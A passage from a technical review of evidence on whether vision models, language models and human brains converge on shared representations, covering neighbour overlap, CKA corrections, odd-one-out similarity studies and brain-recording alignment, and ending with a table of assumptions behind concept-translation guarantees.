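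They also give an idealised argument. Suppose each event in the world produces one picture and one caption, and no two events share a picture or a caption. A model learns to represent observations as vectors, so that two observations have a large inner product if they tend to occur close together in time. Under certain conditions, the best inner product is the logarithm of how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance, plus a constant. For example, if two events each account for 1% of observations and together make up 0.1% of pairs, they occur together ten times as often as chance, and the logarithm is 3.3 bits.

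This ratio is the same for pictures and captions, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same distances between events, and a rigid map would take one representation to the other. Like the theorem on joint-embedding models, the argument assumes that every observation reveals the event behind it. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and captions don't meet this condition.

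Huh and colleagues measured convergence using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each one, they found the ten nearest pictures in a vision model and the ten nearest captions in a language model, then counted how many matched. Better language models generally shared more neighbours with vision models. The highest score was 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 shared neighbours by chance. They left open whether this counts as strong agreement.

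Neighbour overlap doesn't correspond to any of the four strengths of translation. Rotating a representation can mix its latents without changing which objects are neighbours, so even a perfect score can't show that single latents match. A low score can't rule out a linear map either. If three objects are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the first object's nearest neighbour is the second. Tripling the first coordinate moves the second object to (3, 0), so the third becomes the nearest, even though the map is linear.

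Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a stronger test, which compares two representations by the similarities between all pairs of items in each. A perfect score on the linear version means the two representations of those items differ only by a rotation or reflection, a shift and overall scale. CKA scores also rose with the size of language models, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that much of the rise could be an artefact, because representations with more dimensions score higher by chance and deeper models offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from.

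Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions and again finding the best score over all pairs of layers. They then counted only the part of the real score that exceeded what shuffled data typically produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are close together, but not on the distances between neighbours or the overall geometry.

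Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found a problem with this correction. The chance level of CKA depends on how many dimensions a layer effectively uses. Because the correction takes the best score over all layers, the layer that scores highest by chance sets its threshold, and that may not be the layer with the best real match. If that chance score grows faster than the real one, the correction can reverse a rising trend. The table gives the average rank correlation between CKA and model size for four families of language models, where 1 means CKA always rises with size.

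| Language models | Parameters | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, either halfway through the models or at the end, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. This doesn't establish that networks are converging on a shared overall geometry, because two of the families had only three model sizes each and the result depended on how the researchers scaled the representations. A simpler scaling method changed the BLOOMZ trend halfway through the models from 0.70 to −1.00.

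### How detailed the agreement is

With only 1,024 pictures, two models may choose the same neighbours because nothing closer is available. Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with up to 15 million. With that many to choose from, a vision model given a photograph of a car might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model might pick a caption about the same make of car. The overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

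The overlap stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern. They point out that the ten nearest of 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024, so the fall in overlap comes at least partly from testing finer distinctions. Both results suggest that vision and language models represent broad categories similarly but details much less so.

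Koepke and colleagues wrote longer, more informative captions for pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. At that length, CKA reached 83% to 92% of its value between two vision models. A measure that gives equal weight to the order of all the distances reached only 51% to 58% of its own value between two vision models. Within single categories, such as one breed of dog, this second measure reached 77% to 85%, so the disagreement isn't only about fine detail.

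Agreement may also have stopped rising with capability. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models. When they measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not continue the upward trend that Huh and colleagues had found. The trend partly continued when they used tests closer to next-word prediction. They kept the vision models fixed, so stronger vision models might raise agreement again.

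*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. The paper compares models by linking all the items in each representation with the shortest possible set of connections and counting how many connections two models share. More capable models shared more connections, but this trend flattened when the connections also had to be similar in length. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared connections joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the test adds little evidence about larger-scale structure.

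None of these scores measures whether individual concepts match. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard et al., 2026) tested this separately by breaking representations into sparse features. Training the features either to translate well between models or to correspond one to one did not reliably achieve the other. In training on otherwise unpaired data from both models, matched examples for as little as 1% of the data were enough to recover the correspondence between individual inputs.

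Even an exact match in structure might not mean two concepts are about the same thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. For example, if ice-cream sales always rose in proportion to temperature, one network could track sales and another temperature, and their representations would match perfectly. Each could be computed from the other, so they would count as translatable under the definition used here, but only while sales and temperature stayed proportional.

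### Similarity judgements by people and networks

Psychologists often study concepts with an *odd-one-out* task, in which people see three objects and pick the one least like the others. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), the largest such data set, THINGS, contains 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. These cover less than 0.5% of the roughly 1.06 billion possible sets of three, so researchers usually give each object a short list of numbers that predicts people's choices, including for the sets no one judged.

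People often disagree about the answer. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), which used an earlier release of the data, reports that individual choices can be predicted with at most about 67% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing.

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compares human odd-one-out choices with 20 million choices generated from an image classifier, VGG-16, using its internal representation of 24,102 pictures of the same objects. It describes the human choices with 68 dimensions and the network's with 70. Two experts judged that most of the human dimensions were about meaning, such as whether something is food. The network had a larger share of dimensions that were visual or mixed, such as "round" or "green and organic". Four other networks had a similar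 visual bias.

The method requires every number to be zero or positive and favours lists with few non-zero entries. This mostly rules out rotations, so the test could in principle detect whether individual components match. But dimensions with similar labels can still differ. Many of the network's dimensions looked like human ones, but a direct comparison showed only an approximate match.

VGG-16 dates from 2014, and later models may be closer to people. For *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements from language models, including some that also process images. The 66 dimensions derived from these judgements were interpretable and corresponded to activity patterns in several brain regions that respond to bodies, places and faces. Du and colleagues conclude that the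 models' concepts are fundamentally similar to human ones but not identical.

Greater capability doesn't reliably bring models closer to people on this task. *Human alignment of neural network representations* reports that the size and architecture of vision models had almost no effect on how closely they matched people, while their training data and objective mattered much more. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compares 77 language models, using 35,000 judgements from each. Models trained to follow instructions were among the closest to people, but the number of parameters made little difference. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), a language model with 70 billion parameters still fell short of the limit set by disagreement between people.

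A person's concepts also seem to be more consistent across tasks than a language model's. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), people compared the meanings of 30 words and, separately, listed features of the same things. People's concepts were organised similarly in both tasks, while the organisation changed more between tasks for the language models of the time. A model's odd-one-out results may therefore partly reflect how it handles that task.

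Researchers can also train models to judge similarity as people do. *Human alignment of neural network representations* describes a linear transformation, learned from people's choices on one data set, that substantially improved the match with human judgments on two others. The networks must therefore already have contained much of the relevant information in a form that a linear map could extract. This is direct evidence that a linear map can translate human concepts into a model's, at least for similarity between everyday objects. Such training does not show what else the network tracks, and it could teach a model to imitate human answers without changing the rest of its concepts.

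These tests can't detect a concept that only the model has. People choose the objects and supply the correct answers, so if a model represented something important that people had missed, its score would either stay the same or fall.

### Brain recordings

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans. Nearly all the scans recorded people reading, listening or watching. In 22 of the studies, researchers fitted a linear map from a model's activations to the brain's responses and measured how well it predicted new responses. Accurate predictions would show that part of what the scan records is approximately a linear function of the model's latents. These studies again test human-into-model translation, and the scans record blood flow rather than individual concepts.

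López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models tend to match the brain better, but studies disagree. Antonello and colleagues found that the match rose with the logarithm of model size. More dimensions make a linear map easier to fit, so Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design. With this control, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that training on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, already gave a nearly maximal match, and that better prediction beyond that point did not improve the match.

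The last two results give little reason to expect that a superhuman model would resemble the brain more than current models do. They also don't show that the resemblance would decline, because a model can learn new concepts without losing the old ones.

Training models on brain data has had mixed results. Meek and colleagues found that training on brain scans or on moral reasoning did not consistently improve the match between models and people. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* reports that a small set of brain signals helped vision models acquire human conceptual structure and recognise unfamiliar concepts.

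### The evidence for each assumption

The table lists the main guarantees that depend on each assumption and how well the assumption is likely to hold between people and superhuman models.

| Assumption | Guarantees that need it | Evidence between people and superhuman models |
|---|---|---|
| Same observables, divided in the same way | Nonlinear ICA, causal representation learning, natural latents, condensation | Good for everyday objects and text that both can observe. Weaker for touch and movement. Doubtful for data that people can't take in. |
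| Equal predictions | Nonlinear ICA, linear maps between last layers, and the basic forms of natural latents and condensation | False overall, since models already predict text better than people. May nearly hold for some familiar observables. |
| Latents that explain all the dependence | Natural latents (for the agent whose latents are the starting point of the translation), condensation (for both agents) | Easy to satisfy for a model's whole state. Fails for people wherever the model finds a pattern they have missed. |
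| Enough shared variation, or interventions on single latents | Auxiliary-variable theorems, causal representation learning, concepts from differences between classes | Both learn from varied conditions, but the overlap is uncertain. Little evidence that an intervention acts on one latent in each. |
| Optimal or near-optimal learning | Causal states, world models inferred from competent behaviour | More plausible as models improve, but accurate short-term prediction does not establish it. False for people wherever a model does better on the same evidence. |
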